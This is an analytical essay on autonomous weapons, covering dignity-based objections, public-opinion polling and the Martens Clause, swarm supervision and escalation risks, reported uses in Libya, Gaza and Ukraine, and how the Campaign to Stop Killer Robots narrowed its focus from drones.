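Bombs and mines, like robots, kill without deliberating. Critics of autonomous weapons can answer the comparison with bombs more easily, because a person chooses where a bomb falls, whereas an autonomous weapon selects targets after the person has finished deciding. Mines are similar to autonomous weapons, since they kill whoever steps on them. But most states have banned mines that target people, mainly because they go on maiming civilians long after a war, so a critic can consistently oppose both weapons.

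In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter to a soldier whether a machine or a human kills him. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life, and that a commander cannot transfer this permission to a robot. But conscripts never agreed to these terms, and soldiers have for generations faced mines, which cannot understand the value of a life either.

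Defenders of autonomous weapons also point out that a missile does the same thing to its victim whether a person or a machine launched it. Heyns accepts this, but replies that the way a life ends affects its meaning, and that people who know a machine may one day select them already live with less dignity. International law does forbid some methods of execution, such as stoning, even where a death sentence is lawful. But a person who is stoned feels the added pain and humiliation, while someone killed by a missile may never learn whether a person or a machine chose him. Heyns's reply is more convincing when applied to people who have to live under such weapons.

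The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher comes closest to that view. Amanda Sharkey describes his position in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). He objects to "inflationary" uses of "dignity" that cover the whole human species or all of morality, and limits the term to a few basic individual rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation. He does not think a machine's decision is humiliating in itself. But he thinks an unpredictable weapon that civilians cannot escape could cause them enough dread to violate their dignity, as other remote weapons can.

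### How much the dignity argument can bear

Critics also complain that nobody has clearly defined dignity. Lim (2019) argues in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. In an ICRC blog post that Amanda Sharkey discusses, Ariadna Pop compares two meanings. If dignity is the value people have because they can govern their own lives, any weapon that harms them violates it. If it is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by a lesser thing might be an insult, but opponents of autonomous weapons had not made that argument. In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta replies to complaints of vagueness by tracing how much the equally broad notion of humanity has shaped human rights, humanitarian and criminal law. He connects this notion to *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that people are human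 through one another.

Amanda Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they go against human dignity, but she says other weapons that cause great suffering do too. She thinks the dignity argument is useful to campaigners because people react strongly to it, and that it works best alongside other arguments. She is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot understand a situation well enough to obey the law, and she sees no good reason to expect this to change.

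Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, recommend the opposite order, with dignity first, because the objection that robots cannot distinguish civilians from fighters no longer applies once they can. Improvements in image recognition since 2018 support their warning. But the dignity argument is not necessarily a good one just because technical progress cannot refute it, and the replies about bombs and mines show that it needs a clearer account of what a human decision adds. It gives a reason to prefer human decisions when other things are equal, but it is much less persuasive if keeping a human in charge would lead to many civilian deaths.

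### Why public opinion became a legal question

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens, proposed the Martens Clause as a compromise. Later treaties, including Additional Protocol I, repeat its appeal to custom, humanity and the "public conscience" in slightly different words.

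Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. On the narrowest reading, it only reminds states that customary law still applies where no treaty rule does. On a broader one, humanity and public conscience help to interpret unclear rules. On the broadest, a weapon could be illegal simply because it offends the public conscience. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not find that the clause made all use of nuclear weapons illegal. Michael Schmitt argued that the clause could add little to the law on autonomous weapons, because treaties already cover how armies may use weapons.

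Human Rights Watch invoked the Martens Clause in *Losing Humanity*. The report acknowledged that there was no consensus, but said that many people found the idea of machines killing without supervision shocking, and that states should take this view into account. This turned a moral reaction into a possible legal argument. The following year, the American political scientist Charli Carpenter measured how common the reaction was.

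### What the polls found

openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes Carpenter's survey. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. A majority were opposed, and Carpenter reports in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that people who were unsure also leaned towards caution. Most respondents from the military were opposed too, although a sample of 1,000 Americans includes very few serving troops. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt later surveyed trainee officers in Australia, most of whom were unwilling to deploy alongside robots that could decide to kill.

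The polling company Ipsos has asked a similar question in many countries. It told respondents that autonomous weapons, unlike drones, select and attack targets without human intervention, and that the United Nations was reviewing them. It then asked respondents how they felt about the use of these weapons in war.

| Poll | Respondents | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 26% |
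| Ipsos, 2017 | Adults in 23 countries | 56% | 24% |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Adults in 26 countries | 61% | 22% |
| Ipsos, 2020 | Adults in 28 countries | 62% | 21% |

India was the main exception, with more supporters than opponents. In 2020, Ipsos also gave opponents a list of reasons to choose from. About two thirds chose the statement that machines should not be allowed to kill because it crosses a moral line, and about half worried that the weapons would be unaccountable. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the last two polls. Ipsos used online panels, which in poorer countries mostly reach educated people in cities. The list also worded the moral objection for respondents, who might not have expressed it that way themselves.

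Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, warned that how a question is framed can bias the answers. Ipsos's mention of a United Nations review, for instance, may suggest to respondents that something is wrong. Respondents also have to imagine what unfamiliar weapons would do, and many probably picture something from a film.

### How context changes the answers

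Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm the opposition was. He asked some Americans a version of Carpenter's question and gave others more information first. Support for developing the weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents also became much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops. He concluded that people should be modest about claiming to know public opinion on a technology that is unfamiliar to most of the public.

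Carpenter objected that Horowitz had based his scenarios on arguments in favour of the weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz denied that this biased the study, and added that a simple question cannot separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons. Both have a point. His experiment shows that some opponents will change their minds if the weapons offer a military benefit, but it does not show how supporters would react to an equally vivid scenario in which the weapons massacred people by mistake.

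Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka came closer to testing the moral objection itself in *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022). Their experiment described a strike that killed civilians to American participants and varied how autonomous the weapon was. Participants approved of the strike less, and thought it less ethical, when the weapon was more autonomous. They blamed the commanders and political leaders about as much in every version, so these participants, at least, did not see the responsibility gap that worried Sparrow.

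In a second experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion*, the same researchers told some Americans how likely an autonomous weapon was to hit the wrong target compared with a human-controlled one. Opposition depended heavily on this comparison, and participants quickly came to prefer the autonomous weapon when it was less likely to hit the wrong target. Reminders about responsibility or the indignity of automated killing had little effect.

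These results might have been peculiar to Americans, so Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about the risk of mistakes changed opinions similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

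Most people therefore dislike autonomous weapons when they first hear of them, often for moral reasons, but many will accept them if they believe the machines make fewer mistakes. This is a problem for Sparrow's argument, which depends on a shared convention that sending a robot to kill people shows contempt for them. If many people will set that convention aside for a lower error rate, it is not yet comparable to the convention against mutilating corpses.

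However, the experiments do not show that the public would welcome real weapons. Participants had to take the error rate as given, whereas a real public would hear it from an army or a manufacturer and might not believe it. Public conscience is also not necessarily the same as majority opinion. Around half of Americans have told pollsters that torture is sometimes acceptable, but few lawyers would conclude that the ban on torture has lost its moral basis. The polls are evidence that the weapons trouble people in many countries, which is a good reason for governments to discuss limits. But their results depend too much on context to make the weapons illegal under the Martens Clause.

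### The case for banning weapons that target people

The dignity argument applies only when the target is a person, not when a Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile. The practical objections about mistaken identity and surrender are also strongest when the target is a person. Many opponents of autonomous weapons therefore want a complete ban on those that target people and looser restrictions on the rest.

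The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives three main reasons for such a ban. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police and security forces would use them, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. Finally, armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them. None of these reasons depends on a theory of dignity, so someone unconvinced by Heyns and Sparrow could still support the ban.

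The ICRC's proposed wording would prohibit systems designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The draft UN text does not include this prohibition. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which does not ban anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC's proposal would similarly allow a weapon to attack a tank and kill its crew. This is hard to defend on grounds of dignity alone, since a machine would have selected the target in that case too, but it makes sense if the aim is to reduce mistakes, which should be rarer with tanks.

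Arkin's objection to a general ban also applies here. If robots came to outperform soldiers, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. A ban would also rule out sentry guns that fire on intruders by themselves, even in a cleared border zone with few civilians. The ICRC replies that nobody could keep the weapons in such places once armies had them. States that feel threatened may not accept that answer. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Mine Ban Treaty since late 2025, citing the danger from Russia.

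## Swarms and the limits of human supervision

Asaro wanted a person to make an informed decision about every life a weapon takes. A swarm makes this harder, because one person may have to supervise a hundred machines that also react to one another. Military planners became interested in swarms because a few people could control many weapons.

### How a swarm coordinates

The standard textbook example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of each one, so he gave every simulated bird the same rules for reacting to its neighbours. Lawlor, in *Boids*, a university lecture, lists three:

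- Keep apart: steer away from any neighbour that is too close.
- Align: match the average speed and direction of the neighbours.
- Stay together: move towards the neighbours' average position.

Each bird reacts only to the birds near it, but the flock moves as one. If the flock meets a pillar, some birds steer left and others right, and each draws its neighbours along. Once they are past, the rule about staying together can reunite the two halves. Researchers call this emergent behaviour, because the splitting and rejoining arise from interactions between units and are not programmed into any of them.

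Robots with a job to do must also share information and divide the work. Suppose someone launches ten drones to search a valley for a missing hiker, and one of them spots a tent. It alerts the others, and each estimates how much time and battery power it would need to take a closer look. The drone that needs the least goes, and the rest spread out to cover its section. If that drone crashes, the others compare estimates again and another takes its place, without further instructions from the person who launched them.

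This is a simple auction, one of several methods that Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, compares:

| Method | How units get their tasks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | One planner collects the data and directs every unit | Finds a good plan quickly | Needs fast, reliable communication |
| Hierarchy | Squad leaders direct small groups and follow a higher-level controller | Quicker local reactions | Still depends on its leaders |
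| Consensus | Units vote or bid for tasks | Works with limited communication | May need several rounds to agree |
| Emergent coordination | Each unit reacts to what others do | Can work without any messages | Hard to predict in detail |

Many drones in the air at once are not necessarily a swarm. If a hundred pilots fly a hundred drones, the pilots do any coordinating, and a light show is coordinated in advance. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the example of Intel's show for the 2018 Winter Olympics. An external computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones, and the drones made no decisions themselves.

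*Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, makes a similar distinction for drones in war. A hundred drones that take off together and follow preset routes are a large salvo. They become much more like a swarm if they exchange information and redistribute targets after losses. People on the ground may be unable to tell the difference.

### From networked soldiers to Perdix

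The military idea of swarming was originally about soldiers. Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), in the RAND Corporation study *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, described it as coordinated strikes from all directions by many small, dispersed units. They wanted to reorganise armies into roughly platoon-sized "pods", joined in larger clusters. The units would need a constant flow of information to converge on a target and disperse again, so an enemy could defeat the method by cutting their communications.

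In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm*, Scharre (2014) applied the idea to robots, arguing that cooperating machines could bring greater numbers, better coordination and more speed to the battlefield. Much of the underlying technology would be widely available, so he urged the United States to learn to use swarms before its rivals did.

In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The drones had no leader, and the Department of Defense said they made decisions collectively, flew in formation and adjusted when drones joined or left the group. The official in charge described them as sharing "one distributed brain", but also said the department's future networks would always have humans in the loop.

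Perdix was a surveillance test, so nobody had to decide whether to attack, but it changed what people approved. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the Air Force at first asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones chose their own paths, so planners had to approve a box of airspace instead.

### Seven people for a hundred drones

Human Rights Watch was uneasy about one person overseeing a large armed swarm, and a calculation shows why. Suppose 100 drones each find a possible target within five minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one. One person would need just over 33 minutes to judge all 100, so judging them within five minutes would take seven people.

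Seven people is a minimum, because it assumes that the requests arrive evenly and nobody pauses. If half of the requests came in the first minute, keeping up would take 17 people. Twenty seconds is also very little time, given that the Reaper crew in Kabul watched an aid worker for hours and still mistook him for a threat.

But most of the drones may find nothing. If only ten need a decision, one person can make all ten in 200 seconds. The number of people required therefore depends more on how many attacks need a decision, and how close together they come, than on how many drones are flying.

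Putting a person on the loop instead does not solve the problem. Someone who watches 100 drones for five minutes has an average of three seconds for each. In an interview with Roght (2017), in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre said that one person can direct only a single-digit number of machines individually. But the same person could give one order to a swarm of 50, 100 or 1,000. What that person decides then depends on the order:

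| What a person approves | Example | What the machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack | This truck, seen on video | How to reach it |
| An area | Military vehicles on this stretch of road for the next half hour | Which vehicles there to attack |
| A type of target | Tanks anywhere in the battle zone | Which objects are tanks, and where to attack them |
| A whole mission | Stop the enemy from reaching the river | What to attack, where and in what order |

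Commanders can prepare broader orders more carefully because they can do so before launch. An hour spent making sure that civilians have left a stretch of road may protect them better than a hundred rushed judgements. But the commander's information can go out of date during the mission. If a bus of refugees turns onto the road after 20 minutes, the order still applies, and the swarm has to recognise the bus without human help.

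A broad order also lets the same mistake happen many times. If the software confuses a certain type of tractor with a tank, every drone running it is likely to make that mistake. A person reviewing each attack might see the wreck of the first tractor and recognize the second.

Scharre suggests dividing the human work, with one person monitoring the drones' condition, another setting goals and a third approving the use of force. The swarm could then search freely and ask for permission only before an attack. This is practical if targets are few and the radio link works, but it also depends on what the drones send back. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report mainly about swarms in disaster response, points out that software filters and ranks the data before operators see it. A reviewer who receives a close-up labelled "tank" may never see the house next to it. Officers who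 review AI-generated target lists at a desk face a similar problem.

Competition makes it harder to keep the seven reviewers. If an enemy's swarm attacks without waiting for human approval, a commander will be tempted to stop requiring approval too. Wood and colleagues warn that as combat speeds up, armies may come to see the human as a bottleneck.

### Whether anyone can predict a swarm

An army can test a single drone thoroughly without learning how a hundred will behave together. A swarm of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of drones that might affect each other, and its behaviour also changes with losses, weather and jamming. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out what a group will do from the rules its members follow. Some specialists consider emergent behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think they can predict simple patterns but not the details.

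Nobody needs to predict each drone's exact route if the whole swarm stays inside an approved area, but it is much more serious if nobody can predict which people or objects the drones will attack. If one drone mistakes a farm building for a rocket launcher and the others treat its report as evidence, the error may look better supported as it spreads, although only one drone has seen the building. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring independent observations before an attack, but reviewers would have to test the whole swarm to know whether the safeguard works.

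Wood and colleagues also ask what an armed drone will do if it loses contact with the rest of its swarm. They fear that a swarm's "reasoning" may be too alien for investigators to reconstruct after a mistake. Armies can choose more predictable designs, such as central control, but the enemy may be able to stop the swarm by destroying or jamming the controller. A commander might value resilience most when attacking air defences, but would need predictability when attacking near civilians.

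### Rapid escalation between opposing systems

In 2017 Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by accident. For example, two hostile states might have swarms patrolling close to each other during a crisis. Each side would fear losing its swarm to a surprise attack, so it would program the drones to react within seconds. If one swarm mistook a manoeuvre for an attack and fired, the other would fire back, and both governments would learn of the battle after it had begun. Neither state could have tested the encounter beforehand, because rivals do not share their software.

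The usual comparison is with financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive the main US share indices down by 5 to 6% within minutes, and prices recovered almost as quickly. Exchanges can suspend trading during such a fall, but nobody has similar authority to stop a fight between two armies.

However, a fight between drones does not have to become a war. Political leaders would still decide whether to send aircraft or troops, and they may care less about lost machines than about dead pilots, as Trump's decision not to strike Iran in 2019 suggests. Governments could also forbid their swarms to fire first, or keep opposing swarms apart. In a RAND wargame published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation, which gives the fear of accidental war some support. But one game is weak evidence of what governments would do, and no real crisis has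 yet tested the argument.

### Mass killing and armed groups

As long as a person has to guide every drone, an attacker needs many trained people to kill on a large scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that autonomy removes this limit, because anyone who could buy a million small weapons could launch them without a million operators. The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* dramatised the idea. Some analysts cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think states might keep swarms as a deterrent in place of chemical or biological weapons.

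Sceptics doubt that such weapons would be as cheap as they sound. A drone that can navigate, communicate and recognise targets needs better equipment than a hobby aircraft. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimates that a drone that finds and destroys a target as part of a swarm costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night drone that can lock on to its target (Mukhina, 2026, *One pilot, five bombers*). At those prices, 10,000 swarm drones would cost $20 million to $30 million, roughly as much as one Reaper. A government could easily pay this, but it would also have to store, transport and launch the drones.

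Small drones also have a short range, so an attacker usually has to launch them fairly close to the target. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases thousands of kilometres from its own territory with 117 small drones it had hidden deep inside Russia. Militarnyi notes that the operation took 18 months to prepare and that the drones did not act as a swarm. Distance is therefore not a reliable protection against a capable state, though few armed groups could organise a similar attack.

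Jamming can cut the links between drones and block satellite navigation. Drones that coordinate by watching one another do not need radio messages, but they still have to find their way and identify targets. Defenders can also use guns, nets, interceptor drones and high-power microwaves; the microwaves may disable several drones at once. These defences make a swarm much less of a threat to a prepared military base, but they are less help to people in an ordinary town because no government can protect every street.

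Armed groups already use drones without swarm technology. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it shot down seven and took control of the other six electronically. Most such groups would find it difficult to develop reliable swarm software, but software is easy to copy once it exists. The greater danger is therefore that they will buy, steal or receive it from a state.

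### What happened in Libya and Gaza

Many news reports named Libya as the first place where an autonomous weapon attacked people. Their source was a March 2021 report by the United Nations panel of experts on the country. According to the panel, armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 hunted down soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar and their convoys as they retreated from the Tripoli area in March 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that explodes when it hits its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

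The panel documented that the weapon was in Libya and asserted that somebody had programmed it to attack autonomously. But it did not describe a specific attack in which the software selected a person, or establish that such an attack killed anyone. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. People certainly decided to send the weapons against the retreating forces, but it remains unknown whether they also chose the individual targets.

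Libya is even weaker evidence about swarms, because the United Nations panel did not report that the drones there had coordinated. In 2019, STM had released a video of what STM presented as a joint strike by several Kargu drones, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it left important questions about communication and control unanswered.

There is better evidence of coordination from Israel's war with Hamas in Gaza in May 2021. New Scientist reported that the Israeli military had used a swarm of small drones to find, identify and attack militants. Israeli media then described a paratrooper company that had used drone swarms in more than 30 operations, mostly to search for hidden rocket-launching squads.

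These accounts support the claim that Israel used groups of drones together in combat. They give few details of how the drones divided the work, so outsiders cannot tell how much the drones coordinated on their own. Soldiers planned the missions, and nothing in the published accounts shows that the software chose whom to attack without human approval.

### Ukraine through 2026

The war in Ukraine is a much larger test. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine's armed forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Most of the autonomy that both sides have added only guides drones through the last part of their flight, for example by keeping them on target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot has already chosen the specific target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons by the common definition.

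The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks on Russian military vehicles without an operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. People choose the area and the type of target in such attacks. Both sources have an interest in how capable the drones appear, and neither established how often the software was wrong.

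Armies can avoid jamming without making their drones autonomous. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio signal to jam, and its pilot can keep control until impact. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that such drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But each still needs a pilot, and Ukraine is short of people.

The bomber unit Lasar's Group saves pilots' time while leaving the decisions to them. As Mukhina explains, a heavy bomber may fly for more than 25 minutes each way. Software plans the routes for up to five bombers, and one pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. If each strike took four minutes, five would take 20 minutes of the pilot's time. The pilot could manage that if the bombers arrived one after another, but not if all five needed attention at once.

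Ukraine has applied the same approach to supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that avoid collisions, and the cargo drones fly there without satellite navigation. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The drones share a control system, but the ministry does not say that they divide tasks among themselves, as a true swarm would.

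Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer comes closer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used it in combat more than 100 times. A typical mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets the zone and orders strikes on targets seen in the video, and the drones determine which bomber carries them out and when. Three people can run such a mission, which previously took nine. Militarnyi reports groups of three, eight and up to 25 drones, and describes even the largest as far from a force of hundreds.

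Russia sends hundreds of long-range Shahed-type drones and decoys at a time to exhaust Ukrainian air defences, but with little coordination among them. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that the drones reassign targets among themselves, although some may relay communications. Colonel Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, told Janes that drones launched together from 200 kilometres away arrive at different times, which gives defenders time to react.

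The war therefore gives little support so far to the fear that swarms will escape human control, because the documented swarms are small and people still order their strikes. But cheap drones can do great harm without autonomy, and human control over targets does not always protect civilians. Russian planners choose where the Shaheds go, and these attacks have killed many civilians. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators, watching by video, had deliberately attacked civilians around the city of Kherson, and concluded that this was a crime against humanity.

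Pressure to reduce the number of operators is nevertheless strong, and the Pentagon is planning a separate command for autonomous warfare. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) quotes Swarmer's aim of replacing all drone operators, but found nobody willing to predict when that would happen.

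## How campaigners moved from drones to autonomous weapons

The scientists and philosophers who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 wanted to restrict remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons. By 2013 a much larger coalition had taken over the cause and narrowed it to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which left out the armed drones that were already killing people. Governments found the narrower subject easier to discuss, and within the year they agreed to hold talks on it.

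### The robot arms control committee's first demands

ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) lists five subjects for governments to discuss, and only one is a ban on autonomous armed robots. The others are the danger that robots will lower the threshold for war, limits on the range and weapons of remotely piloted systems, a ban on nuclear-armed unmanned systems, and a ban on robot weapons in space.

In 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) held a workshop in Berlin. That September, its member Steve Wright told the Guardian that every arms fair was selling drones and that it was naive to think they would stay in the hands of governments (quoted in ICRAC 2010). He wanted a treaty to limit the spread of drones.

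The workshop's Berlin Statement proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, with possible exceptions where militaries had long used automation or needed it to protect people from immediate threats. These exceptions would probably have covered the Phalanx gun. For remotely piloted weapons, it proposed limits on range, payload, endurance and the number each state could have, and restrictions on very small armed machines. It also said that a state has no right to violate another's sovereignty just because its aircraft has no crew, which applied directly to the American strikes in Pakistan. A majority of the participants voted for the statement and 21 people endorsed it by name, but others disagreed about the ethics and the political strategy.

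### How Human Rights Watch narrowed the cause

At first, few people outside universities followed the debate about autonomous weapons. In April 2011 Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The following month the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi published a report that covered both drones and robots. In March 2012 the British group Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to propose an outright ban.

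Human Rights Watch had far more influence. In October 2012 it met six other organisations in New York to set up a campaign, and in November it published the report *Losing Humanity*, two days before the United States issued a directive on autonomous weapons. The report's press release, *Ban Killer Robots Before It's Too Late* (2012), concentrates on civilians. It argues that the machines would lack the human qualities that restrain killing, and that there might be nobody to answer for the harm they did. It leaves out ICRAC's worries about sovereignty, nuclear weapons and space.

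Charli Carpenter, who later polled Americans on the subject, welcomed this focus in a post on Duck of Minerva. She thought an argument about protecting civilians was most likely to persuade humanitarian lawyers and armed forces. A commenter objected that this argument was a weak foundation because the campaign would get stuck in debates about what AI could do. He thought the real objection was that robotic warfare threatened humanity as a whole, and he wanted any treaty to restrict drones too. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners often choose the part of an argument that will work on a particular audience and leave out the rest.

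### The campaign's launch and the first United Nations decision

The coalition went public in London on 23 April 2013, when a friendly-looking robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. The day before, 60 people from 33 organisations had met to plan their strategy. In its launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the coalition demanded a treaty against developing, producing or using such weapons. It gave four main reasons:

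- Robots would lack the judgement to follow the laws of war.
- It would be unclear who was legally responsible for what they did.
- Once one country deployed them, others might feel compelled to follow.
- Governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers would die.

Critics had been making the last of these arguments about drones for years. The first two apply much less to drones, because an operator chooses each target.

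A month later Heyns presented his report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council. He asked each government to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using them until states had agreed on an international framework. This was more cautious than the campaign's proposal because it left open what the framework would permit. He also saw more continuity with drones than the campaign did. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, quotes his warning that autonomous weapons could take the problems of drones and high-altitude bombing to their "factual and legal extreme".

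Twenty states spoke in the debate on his report, which was the first debate on the subject in any diplomatic forum, and 16 more made statements at the UN General Assembly that October. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in November the 117 members of the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. The decision committed them only to four days of talks. Carpenter predicted that campaigners might take their cause elsewhere if the CCW produced weak rules.

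Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban at the May 2014 meeting. In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) announced that the committee had achieved the first part of its mission. He reprinted only the first two of the founding statement's five subjects, leaving out the limits on remotely piloted drones. Two months later, the committee replaced the statement with one that opens with a call for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons in all circumstances (Sauer, 2014, *ICRAC's new mission statement*).

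### Why the campaign left drones aside

In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why humanitarian groups chose to campaign against autonomous weapons that did not yet exist, and that most people had never heard of, when drones were already controversial.

Campaigners usually answered that a person controls a drone. Steve Goose, who ran Human Rights Watch's work on arms, said in Global Issues' *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines* (2013) that with a drone a human selects the target and decides when to fire. A court could try that person for breaking the law. The main dispute about drones was over whom the United States could kill, and existing law already covered that.

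Campaigners also had practical reasons to focus on autonomous weapons. Armed forces had been using drones for a decade and many more wanted them, so a ban would have required governments to give up something they valued. The campaign argued that nobody had yet bought the weapons it was worried about. Its leaders also knew how to campaign against a type of weapon, whereas a campaign about targeted killing would have needed different skills and allies. Goose chaired the international coalition against landmines and cluster munitions, and Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the work on cluster munitions. Mary Wareham, the new campaign's coordinator, had worked on the treaties banning both.

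### The precedent of blinding lasers

Landmines and cluster munitions had injured people for decades before most states banned them. Campaigners looked to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a weapon in advance.

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts on the weapons' effects. It publicised photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and warned that a blinding laser might cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The United States at first opposed a ban but later supported one. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

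Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, presents the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. It recalls that governments had the same worries about lasers as they now had about autonomous weapons, including that cheap copies would reach terrorists and repressive regimes. It also answers critics who asked why states needed a treaty, since autonomous weapons that could not tell civilians from fighters would already be illegal. Sweden had faced the same question about blinding lasers in 1994. It believed they were already illegal but wanted an explicit rule, because other governments disagreed and a general principle would not settle the matter.

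The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thought the comparison with blinding lasers was misleading. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is not especially useful, states have not already adopted it, and others can detect violations. She found that only one of the twelve, pressure from civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

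Blinding lasers met many more of her conditions. States gave up very little by banning them, because armies could still dazzle enemies temporarily and use lasers to aim weapons, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. The ban was so narrow that it still allowed lasers that kill, an oddity that Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* also criticises. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can react faster than people and work where people cannot survive, and governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous.

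Crootof's list is a guide to what governments will accept, not a set of strict requirements. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 even though armies had used them for generations, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. She was right that the laser protocol is weak evidence that states will give up a weapon they expect to need. It does show that states can ban a weapon through the CCW before anyone uses it in war. Crootof wanted states to regulate autonomous weapons, preferably through a framework treaty to which they could add rules on particular problems.

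### What the choice cost

The Berlin workshop's proposed limits on drones lost their main sponsors just as drones began to spread. Some would have been easier to check than a ban on autonomy, because inspectors can count aircraft and estimate their range but cannot tell from the outside whether an aircraft's software can choose targets. The limits would also have applied to any drone that later became autonomous. The proposed restriction on very small armed machines looks especially relevant after the mass use of small drones in Ukraine.

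Making human control the dividing line also risks suggesting that killing is acceptable as long as a person approves it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected the Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson, or the American strikes that first drew public attention to drones.

However, a broader campaign probably would not have achieved these limits, because they would have needed the support of the states that were making and buying armed drones. Pakistan, one of the first five states to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, could support that narrower cause without giving up armed drones of its own, and so could many other governments that were buying them. Campaigners could also work on drones and autonomous weapons separately, as Article 36 did.

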